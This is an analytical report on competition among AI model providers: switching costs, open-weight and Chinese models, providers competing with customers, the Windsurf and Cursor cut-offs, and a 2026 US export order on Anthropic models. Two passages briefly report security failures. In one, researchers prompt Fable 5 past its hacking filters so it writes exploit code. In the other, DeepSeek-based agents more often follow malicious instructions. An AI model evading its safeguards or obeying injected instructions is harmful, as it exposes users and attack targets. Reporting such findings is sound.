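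Customers appear more mobile in surveys than in records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Wang and colleagues report that 81 per cent of large companies were testing or using at least three model families, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. But in the Azure records, he, Demirer and their colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others sent over 90 per cent of their usage to a single model, which suggests that they were mainly trying out other models.

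The Azure records could overstate or understate how many suppliers a firm used. The widely used models on Azure at the time were nearly all OpenAI's, so a firm with two models might still have had one supplier. A firm that also bought Claude from Amazon would look more loyal to OpenAI than it was.

A second supplier can be useful even if it gets little traffic, because the customer has already signed a contract and tested its software with that supplier. According to Tunguz, Cursor said OpenAI handled only about 5 per cent of its traffic when OpenAI gave notice of a cut-off.

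Price is only one factor even when customers choose between hosts of the same model. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one of them cuts its price by 10 per cent, its usage rises by about 11 per cent. The increase should be far larger if customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, but hosts differ in speed and reliability. Some of the increase also comes from OpenRouter's routing software, which takes price into account, so customers themselves may be even less sensitive to price. Customers also keep using old versions of models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that, in its sample, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models together received more requests than the newer V3.2.

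### What a switch costs

The contract-review company could probably send its first request to a new model within an hour. OpenRouter accepts requests for all its models in one format and lets a developer name a fallback in case the first choice fails. It charges a 5.5 per cent fee on the credits customers buy. Checking whether the new model writes good memos would take more work than switching to it.

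Suppose the company reruns 500 old contracts and asks a lawyer to compare the new memos with the old ones. At Fable 5.2's prices, the 500 memos would cost $216. If each comparison takes 15 minutes, the lawyer needs 125 hours, or about three working weeks. The company then rewrites its instructions to fix any problems she finds and tests some of the contracts again. It also has to agree on terms with the new provider, and its law-firm clients may want to approve another company handling confidential documents. None of this is prohibitively expensive, but it is hard to finish in 30 days if nobody has started, and cheaper tokens would barely help.

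A larger organisation has to change more when it switches models. Marciniak's *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists data, workflows, security processes and staff skills that a customer may have adapted to one supplier. He also warns that several models may depend on the same cloud company, so a customer with two model providers could lose both at once. Wang and colleagues think switching costs are rising, and observe that many companies keep older OpenAI models because they "work well enough". Keeping an older model is weaker evidence of lock-in than it sounds, since a satisfied customer has little reason to move.

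The people who use an AI product often can't choose its model. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, made Claude its default model in August 2026, according to Tunguz. A business that wants another model has to negotiate with Salesforce or switch to different software. Companies now buy most of their AI systems ready-made, so many depend on a software supplier to switch models for them.

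How easily customers can switch also depends on the job. Legal requests on OpenRouter cost an average of 16 cents per million input tokens in late 2025, a fiftieth of what Fable 5.2 costs now. At that price, the contract-review company could have a model read a contract for less than a cent. Many of those requests were probably simpler than a full risk memo, but they show that some legal work doesn't need a frontier model. Programmers used more capable models, and their usage was more concentrated than usage across the whole market, about as concentrated as a market split equally among two or three companies.

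### Open-weight models as the outside option

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, a figure Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress. Model versions often remain available for longer than seven months. OpenAI is retiring the August 2025 version of GPT-5 after sixteen months, so at the average lag a customer would have had about nine months to test an open model of similar ability before the retirement.

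But an average can hide large gaps in particular fields. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts that closed models will widen their lead in areas such as law and healthcare, because their developers increasingly train on material that isn't on the public web. If so, the contract-review company will probably wait longer for an open model that matches its current one.

Price is the main attraction of open models. Demirer and colleagues found that they cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, partly because anyone with enough chips can offer to run them. In late 2025, 14 open models on OpenRouter had at least ten hosts each. Another 137 had only one host, and if that host stopped offering the model, customers would have had to find a new one or run the model themselves. However, the executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues said that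 the total costs of open and closed models were converging, and over a third preferred closed models.

Large American companies had been using open models less. Tully and colleagues report that open models' share of enterprise use fell from 19 per cent in 2024 to 11 per cent in 2025, and that Chinese models made up only 1 per cent of all API use. Smaller developers were much keener on open models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens on OpenRouter rose from as little as 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that developers had published over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026.

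Customers who count on open models also need developers to keep releasing them, because customers can keep the copies they have but may not get later models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must expect a later payoff. They could stop open releases if it doesn't come, and some already attach conditions. Tunguz reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026 under a licence that requires hosts with over $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before using it commercially.

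### The House report on Chinese models

American politicians may restrict access to Chinese open-weight models before the models' developers do. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report that calls American companies' use of these models a security risk (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). It compares the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, because it was cheap and it worked. The report warns that Chinese models could become just as entrenched, and that removing them would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

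The report uses Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as case studies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American computers, and one of its assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

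These details weaken the comparison with Huawei. Replacing Huawei's equipment meant sending engineers to remove it from masts, whereas Airbnb could replace Qwen by retesting its software and repeating its customisation. Alibaba can't switch off Airbnb's copy or raise its price. Airbnb's access to Qwen is therefore more secure than its access to a closed American model would be.

The security concern is stronger, because a model can behave badly on any computer. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that ordinary tests may miss some of the ways Chinese models differ. It says that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. That is a serious defect in an assistant that reads messages from strangers, though a company can test for it before adopting a model.

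American companies may still use Chinese models, although some government departments have banned them. The report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models instead. It acknowledges that the United States doesn't yet have an open-weight model that competes on price and performance. If the ban took effect before such a model existed, federal contractors would lose some of their cheapest substitutes and become more dependent on the few American companies that sell closed models.

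## What happens when a provider competes with its own customers?

In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, mostly as plugins for its Claude Cowork application. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell specialised software to the same professions, fell on the news. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that the fall was probably an overreaction, since most law firms will still want an outside vendor to check software that their work depends on. The contract-review company would have more cause for concern, because Anthropic supplies its main input and can now sell similar software to the same law firms.

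Model developers have good reasons to move into applications, where they hope for better margins than on tokens. If rival models become similar, competition will push down token prices, and developers will still have data centres to pay for. Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products will need to bring in $650 billion a year for investors in AI infrastructure to earn a 10 per cent return.

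A new competitor is usually good for the people who buy the software, even if it also supplies its rivals. The worry is foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of a market or weakening them by denying or degrading an input they need. A provider can clearly do this to its API customers, but it is much less clear that the provider would gain from doing so.

### Why exclusion might not pay

Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist gains nothing by excluding the firms that buy from it. The finished product yields only one monopoly profit, and the monopolist can collect all of it through the price of the input.

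Suppose a provider has the only good model for writing software. Running the model costs it 30 per customer. Turning the model into a coding tool, with an interface, support and marketing, costs another 25, and programmers will pay 80 for the tool. If the provider sells the tool itself, it earns 80 − 30 − 25 = 25. If it instead sells API access to an equally efficient toolmaker, that firm can pay at most 80 − 25 = 55, so the provider earns the same 55 − 30 = 25. If the toolmaker can build the tool for 20, the provider can charge 60 for access and earn 30. On this argument, a provider should welcome good toolmakers, since they raise the price it can charge for its model.

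Now suppose the provider charges 60 for access, but its rival's costs are no lower than its own:

| Per customer | Rival that buys the API | Provider's own application |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the finished tool | 80 | 80 |
| Cost of the model | 60 | 30 |
| Cost of the application layer | 25 | 25 |
| Profit | −5 | 25 |

This is a margin squeeze. The gap between the price of access and the price of the finished tool is 20, but building the tool on top of the model costs 25. The provider's own application team would also lose 5 on every sale if it had to pay 60 for the model, so the rival's loss doesn't show that it is inefficient. The rival can break even only if the provider cuts the price of access to 55 or raises the price of its own tool to 85.

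But the squeeze hurts the provider too. It earns 30 when the rival makes a sale and only 25 when it makes the sale itself. If the rival has 100 customers, the provider earns 3,000 by supplying it. If the rival closes and every customer moves to the provider's tool, the provider earns 2,500. If the rival survives by switching to another company's model and keeps half its customers, the provider earns 1,250. To break even, the provider needs exclusion to bring in another 500 in the first case and 1,750 in the second. Exclusion therefore costs the provider more when there are other good models the rival can switch to.

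### What could make it pay

A provider can gain from raising its rivals' costs without driving them out of business. A toolmaker that has to change models at short notice pays for the switch and may have to raise its own price. If that lets the provider charge 90 for its tool, it earns 35 per customer, 5 more than it earned by supplying the rival. After a year of losing 5 on each sale, the provider would need about another year to recover the loss. A strict Chicago economist would object that the provider could have collected the extra 10 by charging more for access. But a provider that publishes one price per token can't easily charge coding companies more than law firms, though it can negotiate with its largest customers.

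A provider can also put a rival at a disadvantage without cutting it off, for instance by answering its requests more slowly, limiting its usage or giving it new models late. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a similar case involving computer chips. An investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips to serve a partner that developed models. This kind of discrimination is harder to detect than a cut-off because the supplier doesn't have to announce it.

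Competing with a customer may also protect the provider's model business. A coding tool such as Cursor lists models from several suppliers in one menu, so its users can switch away from any of them in seconds. The toolmaker can also develop its own model. Cursor launched one, Composer, in October 2025, partly to depend less on the big laboratories, as Au Yeung (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal. In the example above, supplying the rival earns the provider 30 this year, and another 30 next year if the customer is still using its model. Selling its own tool earns 25 in each year. If the chance that the rival will have moved the customer to another model by next year is more than one in three, the provider earns more on average by taking the customer now, if it can. That isn't a high threshold in a market where the leading models change every few months.

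The provider can also learn from its customers. Ramzanali and Rajan warn that model providers might use customer data to build copycat products. Even without reading that data, a provider can see what its fastest-growing accounts make, such as coding tools. When a reporter asked Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, about competing with API customers, he called it a "delicate question for all of the labs". Learning from customers is mainly a reason to enter their markets rather than to cut them off, because a provider stops learning from a customer when it stops supplying it.

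A provider's investments can bias it much as its own products can. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models among others. If the contract-review company switched from Anthropic to OpenAI, it would move from a supplier that sells legal tools to one that owns part of a competitor.

Coding is the best place to look for a margin squeeze in practice. Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, when Cursor was already one of its most important customers. Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualised revenue late that year and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. In *The Power of Defaults*, Palazzolo wrote that Cursor and other buyers of AI models were hurting because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly held their prices steady.

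These reports are consistent with a margin squeeze but don't establish one, because programmers may have preferred Claude Code. To apply the test in the table, an outsider would need to know how many tokens a typical subscriber uses and what those tokens cost to produce. Providers sell their coding tools largely through flat monthly subscriptions, which obscure both numbers. A generous subscription could squeeze rivals who pay by the token or be an ordinary discount to win new users. American and European courts also treat margin squeezes differently.

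### Bans on competing models and on competing products

Most of the dispute over contract terms turns on whether a provider prohibits rival models or rival products of every kind. Brookings quoted the relevant clauses in March 2026:

- **OpenAI:** customers may not use its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".
- **Google:** customers may not use its services "to develop models that compete with the Services".
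- **Anthropic:** customers may not use its services "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models.

Under OpenAI's and Google's clauses, Cursor can use GPT or Gemini to run an editor that competes with Codex or Gemini Code Assist, but it can't use their answers to train its own model, Composer. Anthropic's broader clause also covers the editor.

A ban on competing products also covers more products each time the provider launches a new one. Before February 2026, the contract-review company could be fairly confident that Anthropic didn't sell legal software. Afterwards it was arguably in breach, although neither its product nor the wording of its contract had changed. Anthropic doesn't enforce the clause against everyone, but a startup can't base its business plan on a supplier continuing not to enforce a contract.

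Brookings overstates the case when it says that all three companies have explicit policies that let them disconnect competing app developers. The clauses it quotes from OpenAI and Google cover only competing models. This gives app developers little protection, because a provider can end a contract without citing competition. Anthropic's standard terms require no reason for termination, and OpenAI relied on a change-of-ownership clause when it decided to drop Cursor.

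### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

Windsurf was a startup whose coding tool used Claude by default. By April 2025 its annualised revenue was about $100 million and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. The press reported a deal in early May. Within a month, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose nearly all its direct capacity for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Ramzanali and Rajan put the notice at five days. Windsurf described it as "less than a week" in a statement now published by its later owner, Cognition, as *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025).

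An Anthropic spokesperson said the company cut Windsurf's access because it was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* reported that Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power. A shortage would explain why Anthropic had to limit some customer's access, but not why it chose Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for the full capacity, according to The American Bazaar.

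Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but not enough to meet demand. Paying users could still choose other models. Free and trial users lost built-in access to Claude and had to get and enter their own Anthropic API key. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* called this requirement a big barrier. Some frustrated users left for competitors.

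OpenAI never completed the purchase, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, which makes a rival coding tool, bought the rest of the company. On 16 July, two days after the press reported Cognition's purchase, paying users regained direct access to Claude, this time to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. The interruption had lasted about six weeks.

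Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic had a second motive, because it was building up Claude Code to sell to the same programmers. That may have made the decision easier. But Anthropic supplied Windsurf in July, when OpenAI was no longer the buyer, even though Windsurf still competed with Claude Code and its owner had a coding tool of its own. The timing fits Kaplan's explanation better than a plan to remove a rival coding tool, though Anthropic may also have had more capacity by then.

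In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models in coding, writing and safety, and Anthropic objected that OpenAI was using Claude to test GPT-5 before launch. Losing access did OpenAI little commercial harm, since it had its own models for everything it sold. But a lab that can't test a rival's model learns less about the weaknesses of its own, including safety weaknesses that matter to people outside both companies.

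The third cut-off came in January 2026, when Anthropic blocked employees at Elon Musk's xAI who were using Claude through Cursor while developing xAI's own models. Cursor kept its access. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper, because it blocked its customer's customer. That seems harsh, since xAI was developing a competing model, a use that OpenAI and Google also prohibit, and Anthropic left Cursor's other users alone. The case does show that buying through an intermediary doesn't protect a company from being cut off. A company in xAI's position has a contract with Cursor but none with Anthropic that could entitle it to notice.

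In each of these cases, Anthropic acted against another developer of frontier models or a company that such a developer was about to buy. None of them involved a provider cutting off an independent application company merely because its product was selling well. That should reassure the contract-review company a little, but not its investors. A startup's owners often hope to sell it to a larger company, and after Windsurf they know that if they agree to sell to one model developer, the startup may lose access to another's models.

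### Figma and competition without a cut-off

Figma makes software for designing apps and websites, and it worked closely enough with Anthropic that Anthropic's Krieger sat on Figma's board. Rowe reports in *Anthropic Just Launched Claude Design* that Krieger resigned from the board effective 14 April 2026, citing no disagreement with the company, and that Anthropic announced Claude Design on 17 April. Figma's shares fell 7 per cent within hours of the announcement, according to Marketing Edge.

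Anthropic does not appear to have restricted Figma's access to Claude. It entered Figma's market, and investors judged that this alone made Figma less valuable. The board seat raises a more specific concern than API data does, because a director hears about products and strategy that would not appear in usage records. The gap was only three days, so work on Claude Design must have begun well before it. That doesn't prove that Anthropic used anything Krieger learned, but it is a good argument for keeping a supplier's executives off a customer's board.

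The launch was probably good news for people who buy design software. Marketing Edge puts Figma's share of the market for interface design tools at 80 to 90 per cent and attributes it partly to high switching costs. Anthropic was new to that market. *Anthropic Drops 'Figma-Killer' as Canva Goes All-In on AI* (Harvey, 2026) reported that Canva, another design company, had launched a major AI product of its own in the same week. A rule that kept model developers out of applications would have protected Figma's market position as well as its independence. Brookings worries about cut-offs but opposes such a ban because the developers bring useful skills to these markets.

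### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's startup fund led an $8 million investment in Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in October 2023, and Cursor sold access to OpenAI's models for nearly four years. Then SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, bought Anysphere for $60 billion in a deal that closed on 14 August 2026.

Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract, which it could cancel only within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the shut-off date, 76 days away, which OpenAI described as the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor would keep access to existing models until then but would get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

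OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, citing a breach of contract by Twitter after Musk bought it and Musk's admission in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. The research firm IDC took the risk seriously in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), noting that Cursor's users generate a large stream of code, corrections and reviews from OpenAI's models, which would be valuable training material for xAI's Grok. IDC added that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing them.

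IDC also thought the withdrawal would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative tool for using OpenAI's models. That gives OpenAI two possible motives, to protect its models and to promote its coding tool, and the evidence favours the first. Before SpaceX arrived, OpenAI had kept supplying Cursor even though it already competed with Codex. OpenAI was also willing to let programmers use its models inside Cursor if they paid OpenAI directly, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to move them to Codex.

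### How much did Cursor depend on OpenAI?

Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and chief executive, who now also runs teams at SpaceX, responded on X on the day of the notice. He wrote that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reported the same figure the next day. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, replied that token use doesn't measure revenue or value, and asked Truell to show how he had calculated the figure.

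The revenue figures suggest a much larger relationship than the traffic share does. 凤凰网科技's *与马斯克断交，OpenAI失去了一家10亿美元大客户* (2026) cites WIRED as reporting that Cursor was among OpenAI's five biggest customers at the start of 2026, and that OpenAI estimated in the spring that Cursor would bring in over $1 billion a year. Amplifying, which tracks coding tools, put Cursor's annualised revenue in June at about $4 billion. If these figures were right and described the same period, Cursor would have been spending about a quarter of its revenue on OpenAI, which handled a twentieth of its traffic.

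These claims probably don't describe the same period or the same thing. Cursor may have moved work to Claude, Grok or Composer between the spring and late August. "Traffic" might also count a one-line suggestion the same as an hour of work by an expensive model. Truell had an interest in reassuring customers, and OpenAI's staff had an interest in looking indispensable. The 5 per cent figure is therefore reasonable evidence that Cursor could have survived the cut-off, but poor evidence of how much its users would have missed OpenAI's models.

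OpenAI could also afford the loss. Its annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, so a billion dollars was about 2.5 per cent of it, and OpenAI would have recovered some of that from programmers who paid it directly or switched to Codex. Still, it was giving up one of its largest customers while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it acknowledged that the decision might damage its reputation with developers.

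### The reversal

Musk responded to the notice by writing that he "couldn't care less". Truell said that Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Reuters). On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. The editor would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*).

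OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections over the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible. Its announcement gave no details, so it is hard to tell whether SpaceX accepted serious restrictions or OpenAI wanted to keep a large customer without appearing to back down. If the protections work, OpenAI had a less drastic option than cutting SpaceX off, although SpaceX might not have accepted it without that threat.

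Cursor's users kept the OpenAI models they already had. The main harm to them was probably a delay in getting Astra and three months in which any team that relied on OpenAI's models had to plan for losing them. An announced cut-off can do some damage even if it never happens, because customers start testing alternatives as soon as they hear about it and some of them won't come back.

### Bargaining power

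Of the two coding companies, Windsurf got less than a week's notice and lost most of its direct supply, while Cursor got 76 days, an extension and then a better deal than the one it had stood to lose. Much of the difference came from their contracts. Cursor had a custom agreement that set out when and how OpenAI could end it. Windsurf's notice was far shorter than the 30 days in Anthropic's present standard terms, but a promise of notice before termination doesn't necessarily guarantee a set amount of capacity in the meantime. A company that depends on one model should negotiate for both a notice period and guaranteed capacity during it.

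Cursor also had alternatives to OpenAI's models. In July it had released Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI division, and it offered the model on every plan. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI's leverage "thinner than it looks" for this reason. Within hours of OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

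Brown's promise is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier conduct. In January Anthropic had blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor. By August SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, owned Cursor, and Anthropic was offering it more access to Claude. IDC suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect its access to SpaceX's computers, which may have mattered more to it than competition from Grok. If so, the best protection for a customer is to have something its supplier needs. SpaceX's enormous data centres give it more leverage than the contract-review company gets from an account worth $51,840 a year.

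Rivalry between providers also helped Cursor for a simpler reason. When one provider drops a customer, another can pick up its business, and Anthropic did so publicly on the same day. Brookings argues that refusing to supply an app developer may not work at present, because developers can switch to an equally capable model. It also warns that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all moving into business applications and might all come to exclude the same competitors. So far they haven't. Any such policy would be fragile, because each provider could profit by supplying the firms that the others had turned away.

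### Workarounds and their limits

The most common workaround is for users to supply their own API keys. A programmer opens an account with the model provider, pastes the account's key into the coding tool and pays the provider directly for tokens. Windsurf's users could do this in June 2025, and Cursor's could have done it after the planned shut-off. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* assured readers that they would not suddenly lose OpenAI's models.

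This preserves access to the model but does little for the toolmaker's finances. In the worked example, a programmer willing to pay 80 for a finished tool would now pay 60 of it to the provider. That leaves 20 for a toolmaker whose costs are 25, as in the margin squeeze. The toolmaker also can no longer choose the cheapest suitable model for each task behind the scenes, and IDC notes that users' own keys don't reproduce Cursor's billing, routing and integration. The provider gains a direct relationship with each of the toolmaker's customers and can advertise its own tool to them.

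Having users supply their own API keys also would not have ruled out distillation, because the model's answers would still have appeared inside an editor that SpaceX owned. IDC thinks direct contracts would have helped OpenAI trace misuse and enforce its terms, which is plausible.

A customer can also buy the same model from another host, as Windsurf did. This works if the provider allows the host to serve that customer and the host has spare capacity. Windsurf could not arrange enough capacity in five days. A backup account already tested under load would have helped.

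The most ambitious response is to stop relying on the provider's model. Cursor built Composer on open-weight models from China's Moonshot, and it says that over 85 per cent of the work in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is its own. It could do this because it raised over $2 billion in late 2025 and later had access to SpaceX's computers. Few application companies have that much money, and those that do may still decide they need a model developer's backing.

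Sacra reports that competition from Claude Code led Cursor to declare a state of emergency and make its own model a priority, and in April 2026 Cursor gave SpaceX the right to buy the company. The sale made Cursor less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI, but it also gave SpaceX, which develops Grok, ownership of the largest independent coding tool. Other toolmakers that want to sell Grok to programmers will now have to buy it from a competitor.

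## What happens when a government restricts access?

Anthropic itself chose to cut off the customers that lost Claude in 2025 and early 2026, but on Friday 12 June 2026 the US government ordered it to keep its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and most customers had another Claude model to fall back on. Still, politicians in Canada, Britain and the European Union concluded that their countries were coming to rely on something an American official could take away in an evening.

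### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with filters that block many requests related to hacking, and had given Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its filters so that it identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

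Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern Time. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic said he gave no specifics.

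The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking is especially hard when people use the models through an API customer's product. The contract-review company's API key doesn't identify the lawyer who uploaded a contract, and that lawyer may be a Canadian working in New York. Anthropic might have made business customers certify who their users were if it had been given a few months' warning. It had none, so it could be sure of complying only by shutting off both models.

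Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, and so did rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the two sides' very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, the order denied foreign spies very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, unlike Lutnick's letter. The best argument for the government is that one narrow bypass may lead to a wider one, and that the model behind the filters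 is, by Anthropic's own description, better at hacking than almost any human expert.

### Does answering a prompt count as an export?

American export law covers information as well as goods. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter to apply the same idea to the use of an AI model. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence, and it takes effect without public rulemaking.

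Export controls may not cover API access, because a customer who sends a prompt never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that an API user sees no weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department took much the same view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the US House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

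Commerce could reply that access amounts to a release because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. With a lot of work, a skilled programmer can reconstruct source code from object code, the version a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The analogy is good, and the case for treating access as a release is if anything weaker, because distillation never reproduces the original model.

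Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some individual answers could count as controlled technology, such as instructions that help someone build tools for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters didn't work. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters worked.

Lutnick also cited two specific powers, and neither fits comfortably:

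- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of use by military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to the citizens of every country.
- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act** allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required interagency and public notice process, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

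Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Commerce withdrew it a week later. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

### How Anthropic got the models back

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence (letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

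On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. S&P Global later called this a partial reversal, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as stating that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". The controls lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and was to return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as soon as possible.

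The government attached conditions when it withdrew the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic's own notice lists commitments, including early government access to new models and computing power for government tests, but does not call them conditions. According to the notice, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other American and foreign partners would get Mythos 5, so officials evidently kept a say over who could use that model after the licence requirement ended.

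When customers regained access, the model had a new filter. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but, by Anthropic's own account, also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The fix took less than three weeks, which lends some support to officials who thought Anthropic could have made it when they asked.

The government also restricted access to OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. At its request, OpenAI released the model on 26 June only to partners whose names it had shared with officials. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026) reports that the limit lasted twelve days. Nobody lost a model they were already using, but a request like this leaves customers with no order to challenge in court. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release. Kessler told Congress that companies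 now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, which makes the system much less voluntary.

### What customers did

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists what affected companies had to do immediately. They had to find every tool that called either model, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version, send those requests elsewhere, and check that the substitute met their promises to clients and any industry rules. For the contract-review company, redirecting requests might have meant changing the model's name in its software to Opus 4.8. Checking the substitute could have taken weeks, for the reasons that make any switch slow.

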